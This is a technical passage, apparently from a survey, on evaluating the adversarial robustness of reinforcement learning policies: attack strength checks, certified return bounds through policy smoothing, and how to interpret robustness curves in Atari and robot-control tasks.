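For a policy, the floor takes the place of zero accuracy. If the curve levels off far above the floor as ε grows, the attack has probably stopped working, but the policy itself can also be the cause, which isn't true of a classifier on a balanced test set. A false observation can only make the victim do things it would do for some observation, so a policy that ignores its input, or never takes the most harmful actions, has a curve that stays above the floor at every ε. A curve can also be flat at small ε because the policy is robust. In the Atari game BankHeist, a policy called SA-DQN earned between 1,233 and 1,237 under every attack at ε = 1/255. A failed attack is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers who trained SA-DQN had proved that more than 98% of its actions would stay the same under any perturbation of that size.

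Comparing an attack with random noise is the easiest check to apply. In the RoadRunner table, noise reduced RADIAL-DQN's return to 23,766, while MinQ and MinBest with momentum left it above 35,000. The differences are at least eight standard errors, so both attacks had failed at this ε. The noise was fairly harsh, moving every pixel by the full ε in a random direction. MinQ's result on HalfCheetah, 5,584 against 5,336 for noise, is less clear because the difference is only about one standard error, but an evaluator still learns nothing about the worst case from an attack that does no better than noise.

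In tests by Qiaoben and colleagues on an A2C policy for Qbert, one-step attacks lowered the score more than iterated ones. Four attacks left the policy with 168, 193, 156 and 47 points when they used FGSM, and with 437, 412, 341 and 301 when they used ten steps of PGD. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five episodes per result. It matters little in practice, because the policy earned 13,564 points without an attack and lost at least 96% of that in every case.

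When a ten-step attack lowers a policy's return less than a one-step attack does, there are two possible explanations. The ten-step attack may have optimised its objective badly, or it may have optimised it well but the objective was a poor guide to return, in which case more steps need not lower the return further. An evaluator can distinguish the two by comparing the objective values both attacks reach on the same observations, before the policy acts. If the ten-step attack reaches a worse value than the one-step attack, it optimised badly.

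One common fault is a step size too small for the number of steps. ARB4WM's iterated attack starts at the clean image and takes ten steps of ε/10, which total exactly ε. A pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps, and a single reversal leaves it at 0.8ε. By contrast, FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε. For the robustly trained Atari policies, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* used 30 steps, each also a tenth of ε, so a pixel's gradient can change sign and the pixel can still reach the limit.

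Both are far below what is usual for classifiers. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, suggests at least 1,000 iterations, starting from random points near the original input. He argues that any realistic attacker who could compute 100 iterations could also compute 1,000. An attacker who has to alter a live camera image before the next frame might be an exception, but an evaluator can pause the simulator. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because at 1,000 iterations per observation, one episode of 1,000 steps takes a million gradient computations, as many as testing a classifier on 1,000 images.

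An attack that passes all these tests may still be weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke 13 published classifier defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks against them. No single strategy would have worked on all 13.

### The cost of a well-tested curve

AutoAttack removed much of the need to tune attacks on classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which introduced it, found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. It attributed these errors to the lack of a protocol that works without adjustment for each new defence. Attackers trained against policies still need that adjustment, so a thorough evaluator has to try many settings.

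*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) tests eight training methods on three simulated robots, at one standard ε per robot. It evaluates each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers with different settings: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust SARSA. Each attacker ran for 1,000 episodes. Earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

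With this much tuning, the order of the attacks changed. Robust SARSA gave the lowest return in 13 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three. Many of the differences are small, but Robust SARSA did best even though it had the fewest attackers and took the least computation. It should also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had already discarded policies that did badly against 40 Robust SARSA attackers.

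The large number of episodes matters because the evaluator reports the lowest of many noisy results. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their averages would lie about 3.5 standard errors below the true value. If returns have a standard deviation of 2,000, which is typical of the less stable policies in the study, the error is about 220 points with 1,000 episodes and about 990 with 50.

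The study reports the interquartile mean, the average over the middle half of the episodes, which can hide failures. If an attack makes a robot fall in a fifth of its episodes, all of those episodes are in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean excludes. One policy for Walker2d had an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002 under Robust SARSA. A policy that earned 4,849 in four fifths of its episodes and nothing in the rest would have the same interquartile mean and a standard deviation of 1,940, but its average return would be only 3,879. The study's figures may therefore lie further above the ideal curve than one would expect from the number of attackers.

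Repeating the evaluation at ten non-zero values of ε would multiply the cost by ten.

| For one method and one robot | One ε | Ten values of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 2,328 | 23,280 |
| Episodes | 2.3 million | 23.3 million |
| CPU-hours | 1,382 | 13,820 |

On a 64-core machine, 13,820 CPU-hours takes nine days. Covering all eight methods and three robots would take about 332,000 CPU-hours, or 216 days on the same machine.

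A design that uses less compute would run all 2,328 attackers at one ε and retrain only the 20 best settings of each attack at the other nine ε values. At the study's average CPU time per attacker, this would take about 1,670 CPU-hours, a fifth more than the full search at one ε alone. The design depends on the assumption that settings that work at one ε also work at the others, which a second full search at a distant ε would test.

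If an evaluator can test either ten points weakly or one point well, the single point is usually the better basis for ranking defences, because weak attacks can cause very large errors, as with RADIAL-DQN, and these errors differ between defences. One strong result also limits much of the ideal curve. Because that curve never rises, a return of 500 at ε = 0.05 means that the ideal return is at most 500 at every larger ε, even if weaker attacks yield higher returns there. At smaller ε, the ideal return is at least as high as it is at 0.05, but the result doesn't show whether the policy fails gradually or suddenly.

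Weak attacks are still useful where they succeed. If FGSM reduces a policy's performance to its minimum at some ε, no further attack is needed at that ε or above. An evaluator can therefore start with attacks that need little compute at every ε, then use trained attackers only where performance is still high.

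## Certified curves that guarantee a minimum reward

A certified curve plots a proved lower bound on a policy's performance at each perturbation limit, valid for every attack within that limit. Attacks alone can't establish this bound, because they show only how much return a policy can lose. A policy's ideal curve lies on or above its certified curve and on or below every attacked curve. If a certificate guarantees a success rate of 0.6 at some limit and the strongest known attack reduces it to 0.7, the ideal value is somewhere from 0.6 to 0.7.

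Certificates also let us compare policies without depending on how strong the attack is. If policy A's certified curve lies above policy B's attacked curve at some perturbation limit, A is more robust at that limit, and a stronger attack on B would only widen the difference.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues certify a whole episode with a method they call policy smoothing:

1. At every step, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the observation, and let the policy act on the result.
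2. Run this smoothed policy for many episodes without an attack and count the successes.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the success probability, usually with 95% confidence.
4. Against any attacker whose perturbations over the episode have a total ℓ2 length of at most B, the success rate is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. With σ = 0.2, an attacker with B = 0.2 lowers this value by B/σ = 1, to 0.645, so the guarantee is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. With B = 0.4, the value falls to −0.355, and the guarantee is about 0.36.

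The evaluator doesn't need the policy's weights or a model of the environment, and never runs an attack. One set of episodes gives the entire curve, because B appears only in the formula. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the noise from earlier steps, but it fails if the attacker can predict the noise about to be added, because the attacker could then cancel it.

The number of episodes limits how far the curve can extend. If a policy succeeds in all of 10,000 noisy episodes, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success probability is 0.9997. The guaranteed success probability then falls to one half at B = 3.43σ.

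### Why the proof for classifiers does not carry over

For a smoothed classifier, the noisy inputs with and without an attack follow two Gaussian distributions with the same shape but different centres. The standard proof uses the overlap between these distributions.

During an episode, the attacker can react to earlier noise. Suppose the noise at the first step makes a Pong policy move up instead of down. The attacker can infer something about the noise from this movement and choose the second perturbation accordingly. Over many episodes, the attacked observations therefore don't follow a single shifted Gaussian, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

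Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by first showing that for any attacker that chooses at random, some fixed rule does at least as much damage. They then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, to find the worst case. This is the set of episodes whose probability the attack reduces most, among all sets that have probability p without an attack.

The last stage of the proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the history up to a late step is fixed, the remaining noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. The worst case then depends only on the length of the remaining perturbation, not on its direction or how it is divided between steps, so the proof can move all of it to an earlier step. Repeating this leaves an attacker who uses all of B to change one number in the first observation.

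The problem now involves only one noisy number. In the worst case, the episode succeeds when the noise in that number is below a threshold. For p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, the threshold is 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.329. Shifting the number by 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.129, or 0.645σ, which gives the 0.74 calculated above.

This attacker is usually not the strongest one in a real task, but the bound is exact in a one-step game where the policy takes the right action only if the first noisy number is below the threshold. Therefore, no certificate based only on p, B and σ can give a higher guarantee.

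### From success rate to return

To certify an average return, the evaluator applies the formula to each possible level of return. Let r₀ be the floor, let r₁ < r₂ < … be the higher returns, and let pᵢ be a lower bound on the probability of a return of at least rᵢ. The average return under attack is at least

r₀ + Σᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ )

Suppose a smoothed policy returns 20 in 80% of episodes, 10 in 15% and 0 in 5%, an average of 17.5. It returns at least 10 with probability 0.95 and at least 20 with probability 0.80. At B = σ, these probabilities fall to 0.74 and 0.44, so the certified return is 10 × 0.74 + 10 × 0.44 = 11.8. The sum has to start from the lowest possible return, since an attack may cause returns lower than any seen without one.

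Bounding many probabilities at once makes each bound somewhat looser. With 10,000 episodes, a standard inequality for this purpose subtracts about 0.014 from every measured probability. A policy that never failed would then have p = 0.986 instead of 0.9997, and its guarantee would fall to one half at a perturbation of 2.2σ instead of 3.43σ.

### The effect of more noise

A larger σ makes B/σ smaller, so the certified curve falls more slowly. It also makes the observations noisier, which can lower the curve's starting point. In this example, doubling σ either leaves p at 0.95 or reduces it to 0.80.

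| B | σ = 0.2, p = 0.95 | σ = 0.4, p = 0.95 | σ = 0.4, p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

If the extra noise does not reduce p, the larger σ is better at every B above zero. If it reduces p to 0.80, the curves cross at B = 0.32.

Each σ defines a different policy, and the defender must choose one before the attack. Taking the highest certified value at each B across several σ therefore gives a curve that no single policy guarantees. For one smoothed policy, an evaluator can validly take the highest of several certificates, provided their confidence levels account for the selection.

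### Pong and Cartpole

Kumar and colleagues tested policies on four tasks, adding noise during both training and evaluation. They used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In the Atari games, they randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, because in a fully predictable game a policy could memorise a winning sequence and ignore its observations.

In one-point Pong and CartPole, the certified curves of smoothed policies lay above the attacked curves of undefended policies at large enough perturbations. Smoothing therefore improved robustness at those perturbation sizes, regardless of how strong the attack was. In CartPole, an undefended policy that saw five frames was much more vulnerable than one that saw only the latest frame, probably because the attacker could influence 20 numbers instead of four.

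Attacks on the smoothed policies did far less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Their attack averaged the policy's action values over 128 noise samples, but the policy acts on a single sample, so a perturbation that works on average may fail at a given step.

The method's certificates for full games of Pong were too low to be useful. The bound has to hold even in an environment where one perturbation can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, each point depends little on the one before, so a perturbation can affect only a small part of the return.

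When the attacker has a limit per step, the certificate also weakens as episodes get longer, because the equivalent B grows with the square root of the episode's length. With p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.02 per step, the guarantee falls from 0.74 for 100 steps to 0.36 for 400 and 0.0004 for 2,500.

For ℓ∞ limits on images, policy smoothing guarantees almost nothing. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 for 100 steps gives a total ℓ2 perturbation of B = 3.29. Even a policy that succeeded in all 10,000 noisy episodes would need noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.96 to guarantee a success rate of one half. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that much noise would hide most of the picture.

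### Tighter certificates

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *ReCePS*, certify the average return directly. They use convex optimisation to find the lowest average return over all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. On CartPole and the Atari game Freeway, their certified curves were higher than those from policy smoothing, especially at larger perturbation limits on Freeway. The advantage shrank as σ grew.

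There is little room for such an improvement in theory. For any distribution of returns, one can build a one-step game where the return falls as the first noisy number rises, which makes the sum over return levels exact. So with unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only the returns of noisy episodes can guarantee more. The gain must therefore come from how the methods handle a limited sample, or from a step in the new method that doesn't always hold.

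*ReCePS* also covers ℓ1 limits on observation perturbations and limits on the number of actions an attacker may replace. For ℓ1, policy smoothing already gives a guarantee at the same B, because the ℓ2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 length.

Another approach uses the policy's action probabilities instead of its returns. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) starts from the largest shift in these probabilities that a permitted observation can cause in each state, and studies the resulting loss of value. The 2020 bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues also starts from this shift.

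### Reward lost to smoothing

Sun and colleagues measured how much smoothing lowers performance on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. On a scale where an ordinary DQN policy scores 1.000 without an attack, adding noise to its observations reduced its score to 0.424. Scores also fell for policies trained for robustness, with RADIAL-DQN dropping from 0.926 to 0.310. These policies had not trained with the noise, whereas those of Kumar and colleagues had, so the figures probably overstate how much policy smoothing as originally proposed lowers performance.

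The paper's own method, S-DQN, puts a denoising network in front of the policy. The network is trained to recover the clean image while preserving good action choices. S-DQN scored 0.989, so most of the loss is avoidable on these games.

Ordinary attacks can make a smoothed policy look too robust. On Freeway, S-DQN scored 34.0 without an attack and 32.0 under standard PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. When PGD included the smoothing noise in its calculations, the score fell to 6.6. Each result is an average of only five episodes, but the difference between the two attacks is many times the spread between episodes.

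Sun and colleagues certify a percentile of the return instead of its average. At B = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without an attack, since Φ(−1) = 0.16. The median can be high even if 40% of episodes end badly.

The certified and attacked curves for S-DQN belong to slightly different policies. In the attack tests, S-DQN chooses each action by a vote over many noisy copies of the observation, while the return certificate assumes one noisy copy per step. The ideal curve of the voting policy is therefore not guaranteed to lie between the two.

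### Training for a higher certificate

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train DQN policies to keep their certified return high. They note that certified returns usually drop quickly to zero as the perturbation limit grows. Their training objective encourages a large margin between the best action and the other actions at each step, because errors at single steps add up over the episode. To keep training stable, the policy also learns to imitate the actions of a second network trained in the usual way. The certified average return was up to twice that of earlier methods.

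In September 2026, Li and colleagues extended the *ReCePS* approach to evaluators who dislike risk. Instead of the average of the return X, they certify

(1/β) · log E[ exp(βX) ], with β < 0

This measure penalises variation. If a policy's return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average is 5, but the measure with β = −0.1 is 3.8. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified curves, including those for the plain average, and helped most at large limits. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious and lowered the curves. The best β for training can therefore differ from the β used in evaluation.

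### Certified actions and Greedy Worst-Case Reward

The action certification rate is the share of a policy's decisions that provably stay the same under every perturbation within ε. If the rate is 100% throughout an episode, the return cannot change either. Below 100%, the rate alone gives no guarantee about the return. In the second version of the earlier ten-decision task, 90% of the decisions cannot change at ε = 0.01, but the one that does change ends the episode early and loses 8 of the 10 points.

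Some action certificates depend on estimates that may be wrong. CROP, a 2022 method for smoothed DQN policies, needs the full range of the network's action values. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the certified perturbation size is 0.007 for a range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 for a range from −3.5 to 3.5. If an evaluator estimates the range from a few episodes and misses the extremes, the certified perturbation size will be too large.

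*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, proposes two measures of the return itself. Both start by calculating upper and lower bounds on each action's value that hold for every perturbation within ε. An action counts as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as every action's lower bound. For example, if three actions have bounds of 4.7 to 5.3, 4.5 to 5.1 and 1.6 to 2.4, the highest lower bound is 4.7, so the first two actions are possible and the third is not.

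Absolute Worst-Case Reward tries every sequence of possible actions and reports the lowest return. It is a true lower bound if the policy and environment are deterministic, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences. Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) runs only one episode, taking the possible action with the lowest value on the clean observation at each step.

GWC is only an estimate. It may be too high, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest return, or too low, because the intervals are often wider than necessary and can include actions that no real perturbation would cause.

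These are some of the results at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, averaged over 20 episodes.

| Policy and game | No attack | PGD | GWC | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| RADIAL-A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |

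RADIAL-A3C keeps its full score in Pong even though a quarter of its decisions could change, while SA-DQN drops to zero in RoadRunner even though 60% of its decisions are certified. The standard A3C policy is harder to judge. PGD attacks don't lower its score, but GWC gives it the minimum of −21. The GWC result may be too low, because interval bounds tend to be loose for networks trained without a robustness objective, so the policy's true worst-case return could be anywhere from −21 to 21.

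Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with the absolute measure on a short part of Freeway, where the policy had 80 frames to earn its first point. The two measures agreed in every episode at three of the five limits tested. At the other two limits, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the other three. Full games allow many more sequences that the greedy choice can miss, so the two measures may agree less often there.

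## What the shape of a curve shows about a defence

The shape of a robustness curve depends on the task and the attack as well as on the defence. Before attributing a flat stretch or a sudden drop to the defence, an evaluator should change the task or the attack and check whether it remains.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) reports results in enough detail to do this. It gives results from three separate training runs for most training methods, and the average return over 20 episodes under each of four attacks for most Atari policies. The attacks are PGD with 30 steps, FGSM from a random starting point inside the permitted region, and two that draw 1,000 random starting points for each frame. One of these two looks for a point that changes the action, and the other looks for the point that leads to the action with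 the lowest estimated value. Unless an attack is named, the Atari figures below are the lowest of the four averages. The defences date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what training can achieve now.

Their own method is a curriculum that raises the training limit by 1/255 at a time, trains several policies at each limit, and continues from the best one. A faster version skips limits that the policy already withstands. They compare the curriculum with ordinary adversarial training at one fixed limit and with the older defences SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN.

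### Where the curve starts

Robust training doesn't always lower a policy's score without an attack, although people usually infer that a defended policy that starts lower than an undefended one has lost performance in exchange for robustness. In BankHeist, an ordinary DQN policy scored 1,326 without an attack. Of two defended policies, SA-DQN scored 1,238, about 7% lower, but RADIAL-DQN scored 1,350.

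A curve can also start low because of one bad training run. Three runs of adversarial training at 5/255 in BankHeist gave clean scores of 1,200, 1,217 and 779. Someone who had trained only the third policy would have concluded that the defence lowers the clean score by 41%, while either of the other two would have given a figure below 10%. To tell the defence's effect from bad luck, the evaluator has to train several policies with each method and compare the two groups.

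A curve that starts high can also mislead, because adversarial training often begins with a finished policy and so gives the defended policy more training. In RoadRunner, one policy trained with a simple curriculum scored 47,925 without an attack, about three standard errors above the ordinary policy's 43,390. Exposure to attacks may have helped, but so may the extra frames, and Wu and Vorobeychik picked this policy as the best of those produced along the curriculum. A fair control would continue training the ordinary policy for the same number of frames without perturbations and choose the best result in the same way.

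### The flat part

A curve that stays flat up to some ε suggests the defence withstands every perturbation up to that size. The widest flat part in these results is in Pong, where all six policies from the curriculum on attacked frames, three from each version, averaged at least 20.1 out of 21 at every limit tested, up to 25/255. The ordinary DQN policy, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all scored −21 at 10/255.

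A weak attack can also produce a flat curve. Wu and Vorobeychik ran the curriculum with RADIAL's training objective instead of attacked frames. Under PGD, one of the resulting Pong policies scored a perfect 21 at 10/255, 20/255 and 25/255. But PGD with 1,000 random starting points per frame reduced its score to −20.9 at 20/255. The gradients of this kind of policy were nearly zero almost everywhere, so they gave PGD almost no direction to follow. The true flat part of the curve ends below 20/255.

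The six policies trained on attacked frames passed the same test, since none of the four attacks lowered their scores by more than a point. This is fairly good evidence, but unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, none of these attacks plans ahead. The PGD attack was also coarse, because its step size of 0.1 is larger than the largest limit, 25/255 ≈ 0.098, so it mostly jumps between the extremes of the permitted region. An attacker trained to minimise return might still show that the flat part of the curve is shorter.

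The task limits how wide the flat part of the curve can be. As with images of different classes, no policy can respond correctly to two frames that require different actions once the attacker can make them identical. For instance, suppose a ball is 100 brightness steps brighter than its background. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 25 steps can darken the ball and brighten the background, but the ball is still 50 steps brighter, so a policy can in principle still find it. At a limit of 50, the ball disappears. In a game where the important object is only 10 steps brighter than the background, it disappears at a limit of 5, whatever the training method.

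If one policy's curve is flat up to 25/255 in one game and another policy's curve is flat up to 5/255 in a different game, that doesn't show that the first policy has the better defence. Comparing policies on the same task removes this problem. The distance between frames that need different actions also gives a rough idea of how much a defence could still improve.

### Sudden drops and training limits

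A steep fall in a curve may mean that ε has passed the limit used in training. The older defences fit this explanation. RADIAL trains with bounds on the network's outputs, which become too loose to be useful as ε grows, so it can train only against small perturbations. Wu and Vorobeychik treat RADIAL-DQN as robust up to 3/255. In Pong it scored −17.7 under PGD at 5/255 and −21 at 10/255.

If the training limit alone set the position of the drop, training at a larger limit would move the drop to the right. Wu and Vorobeychik trained nine Pong policies on frames attacked with random-start FGSM, three each at limits of 10/255, 20/255 and 25/255. The table shows how eight of these policies performed at the limit they were trained at.

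| Training and test limit | Random-start FGSM | 1,000 starts, lowest-value action | 30-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 20.1 | 18.1 | −16.7 |
| 10/255 | 20.7 | 12.7 | −17.7 |
| 20/255 | 20.4 | −8.4 | −17.9 |
| 20/255 | 20.6 | 6.7 | −20.9 |
| 20/255 | 17.8 | −7.0 | −20.5 |
| 25/255 | 19.6 | −18.9 | −21.0 |
| 25/255 | 19.0 | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| 25/255 | 21.0 | −8.4 | −19.4 |

The ninth policy, trained at 10/255, scored −21.0 under PGD.

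Every policy in the table wins easily against the method that generated its training attacks and loses badly to PGD at the same ε. The policies had learned to resist one way of searching for perturbations, and their performance under PGD drops at or before the training limit. A curve drawn with random-start FGSM would be flat up to that limit and would seem to confirm that training had worked. An evaluator can test whether a drop reflects the size of the training perturbations or the method that produced them by running a different attack at the training limit.

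Wu and Vorobeychik encountered the same problem in FruitBot, a game with procedurally generated levels. They stopped training once random-start FGSM no longer lowered the return at the target limit, even if PGD still did. Further training on harmless perturbations made the policy less robust.

The steepness of the drop, unlike its position, may come from the task. Wu and Vorobeychik report Pong results for 27 policies under attack at three limits each, and 70 of the 81 results are within two points of 21 or −21. Whatever the defence, the policy usually wins or loses almost every point. This makes sense because every point in Pong poses much the same problem, so an attack that makes the paddle miss once can make it miss again. Curves for other tasks can be steep for a different reason, such as a single fatal decision, as in the ten-decision example.

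In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the same curriculum gave a gradual decline. A typical policy scored 34.0 without an attack, then 28.8, 21.6 and 17.4 under attacks of 10/255, 15/255 and 20/255. Since the training method was the same, the flat line in Pong and the slope in Freeway mostly reflect the games. When several policies are tested on the same task with the same attacks, the position of a drop can be informative about the defence, but its steepness is much less so.

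Testing at widely spaced perturbation sizes can also make a decline look sudden or hide where it begins. With Pong results at 0, 10/255, 20/255 and 25/255, a fall in reward from 21 at 10/255 to −21 at 20/255 might occur within a single step of 1/255 or over the whole interval.

More training doesn't necessarily move the drop to larger perturbations. In Pong, a simple curriculum that trains only one policy at each limit ran for 25 rounds, and all three of its runs scored −21 at 20/255. The faster version of Wu and Vorobeychik's curriculum took 19.3 rounds on average and still scored about 21. It kept the best of several policies where necessary, but it also started from RADIAL-DQN, while the simple curriculum started from an ordinary DQN policy. The number of rounds therefore can't explain the gap in scores, but the comparison doesn't show how much each of the other two differences contributed.

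### Gradual slopes

People often prefer a gradual slope to a sudden drop because a slightly larger perturbation then does only slightly more damage. But a curve can also be gentle because the policy's reward was already low without an attack. Jumper, a platform game with generated levels, pays 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise. An undefended PPO policy averaged 8.69 on its training levels and 2.94 on the same levels under PGD at 40/255, a loss of 5.75 points. On a broader set of levels, it averaged 4.22 without an attack and 2.50 with one, a loss of only 1.72 points.

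The policy, the attack and ε are the same in both cases, so the gentler slope on the broader set can't reflect a better defence. Dividing by the clean score still makes the policy look more robust on the broader set, where it keeps 59% of its score, compared with 34% on the training levels. Both curves end at similar heights, which suggests that a quarter or more of the levels are easy enough to finish even under attack. If so, the policy has lost nearly everything it could lose on both sets. An evaluator could check this by running each level with and without the attack and counting how many of the levels finished without the attack are failed under it.

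Averaging can also produce a slope, as it does when ARB4WM averages ten tasks that may each collapse at a different ε.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* trains a set of five policies for each simulated robot and chooses one at random for each episode. After every episode, it raises the probability of choosing the policies that have earned high returns. Under random perturbations on four robots, the set's return fell more slowly with ε than the returns of two older robust policies, but all three returns were nearly equal at the largest ε on Hopper.

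After enough episodes against the same attacker, the set's return approaches that of its best policy at that ε, so the set's curve follows the highest of the five policies' curves at each ε. Suppose one policy earns 6,000 up to ε = 0.1 and then collapses, while another earns 4,000 up to ε = 0.3. Their combined curve falls from 6,000 to 4,000 at 0.1 and collapses only at 0.3, although each policy on its own fails suddenly. With five policies, the steps can look like a slope. The defender gets this return only if the attacker keeps the same strength long enough for the defender to find the best policy, which took up to 800 episodes in the paper's tests. Plotting the five policies separately would show whether any of them declines gradually.

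A defence with a steeper curve can still be the better one. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD at ε = 0.15 lowered the set's return from 7,095 to 4,411, a loss of 2,684. WocaR-PPO, an older method that trains a policy on estimates of its worst-case return, fell from 6,032 to 4,269, a loss of only 1,763. The set lost more because it started higher, and it still finished slightly ahead.

### The end level

When a curve levels off well above the floor, the attack may have stopped working, even if the defence appears to preserve part of the policy's ability against perturbations of any size. One Pong policy trained with the simple RADIAL curriculum scored 12.9 under PGD at a perturbation limit of 20/255 and 12.8 at 25/255, but random-start FGSM reduced its score to −21 at both limits.

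The task can also set the level at which a curve flattens. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored 30.0 without an attack, then 19.3, 19.3 and 20.0 at perturbation limits of 10/255, 15/255 and 20/255. Several other policies reached a similar level. RADIAL-DQN scored between 21.8 and 21.9 under random-start FGSM at all three limits, and the three policies from the full RADIAL curriculum scored between 20.7 and 21.2 at 20/255 under their strongest attacks.

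A chicken that always moves forward probably earns about 21 points, because cars push it back but don't end the game, so it keeps getting across. An attacked policy that falls back on this one action would get about the same score at any ε. This explanation is more likely than the coincidence of different defences all preserving the same amount of skill.

To check, an evaluator can measure the return of policies that ignore their observations and repeat a single action. In CoinRun, another game with generated levels, Wu and Vorobeychik found that repeating one action earned about as much as RADIAL-PPO, whatever the size of the perturbation, so they left the game out of their experiments.

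Falling back on a safe action still has some value. In Freeway at 10/255, SA-DQN scored 19.3 and an ordinary DQN policy scored 0. But SA-DQN's return under attack would have to be clearly above that of the best constant action to show that the policy still responds to the cars.

### Crossings and the strength of training attacks

When two curves cross, people usually conclude that one defence is better against small perturbations and the other against large ones. Training at a fixed perturbation strength can produce this pattern because the policy specialises in the perturbations it was trained on.

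Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid this specialisation by adapting the attack's strength to the situation. They argue that a strong attack at a critical moment can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing from it, while a weak attack at an easy moment teaches it little. Their attacker must therefore leave part of the achievable return intact. If a policy could earn C from the current situation without an attack and W under the worst permitted attack, then a policy adapted to the training attack must still be able to earn at least

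W + α(C − W)

where α is between 0 and 1. With C = 10, W = 2 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 within reach.

Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a simulated robot, so a neural network estimates the return for 40 candidate strengths in each state. The method takes the largest strength, up to 0.3, that meets the condition as a limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, with a 99% chance that it is no larger than this limit. The distribution favours small values but occasionally produces much stronger attacks, up to 0.5.

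Schott and colleagues tested policies for HalfCheetah at six ℓ2 attack strengths from 0 to 0.2. A policy trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Policies trained at strengths drawn uniformly from a range held up across more strengths. In the main comparison, the adaptive policy with α = 0.6 beat both kinds at every non-zero strength and had a higher return without an attack. Its advantage is less consistent in the appendix, which covers three attack methods. At some strengths, policies trained for those conditions slightly beat the adaptive one, but they do worse than it without an attack or under stronger attacks.

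These results support the idea that crossings come from training at a fixed strength, but they don't establish whether adapting to the situation helped. Even when the maximum permitted strength is 0.3, the adaptive method draws an average strength of only about 0.065, and fewer than one in twenty draws exceed 0.2. Uniform sampling from 0 to 0.3 has an average of 0.15. Part of the advantage may therefore come from training mostly on small perturbations. Training a policy with the same distribution of strengths, but with the same maximum in every state, would separate the two explanations.

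It is also unclear how well the result holds under other attacks, because the main comparison uses the same one-step method for training and testing. The adversarially trained Pong policies also looked strong under such a test.

The table gives Wu and Vorobeychik's Jumper results, which show how training strength affects average return on the training levels under 30-step PGD. The first two rows are for single policies, and the others are averages of three training runs. Each result comes from 1,000 episodes per policy.

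| Training | No attack | ε = 10/255 | ε = 20/255 | ε = 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 3.61 | 2.94 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 5.43 | 2.45 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial, 10/255 | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.29 | 1.10 |
| Adversarial, 20/255 | 6.47 | 6.16 | 5.11 | 2.03 |
| Adversarial, 40/255 | 7.24 | 4.79 | 4.30 | 3.84 |
| Curriculum | 8.84 | 8.58 | 8.51 | 7.15 |

Policies trained at 10/255 do better than policies trained at 40/255 when the test limit is 10/255 or 20/255, but worse when it is 40/255. The curves cross this way for every pair of training runs. At a test limit of 40/255, the policies trained at 10/255 do even worse than ordinary PPO. Matching the training limit to the test limit doesn't always help, though, because training at 10/255 works about as well as training at 20/255 when the test limit is 20/255.

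RADIAL-PPO crosses ordinary PPO twice. It is worse without an attack, better at 10/255 and worse again from 20/255.

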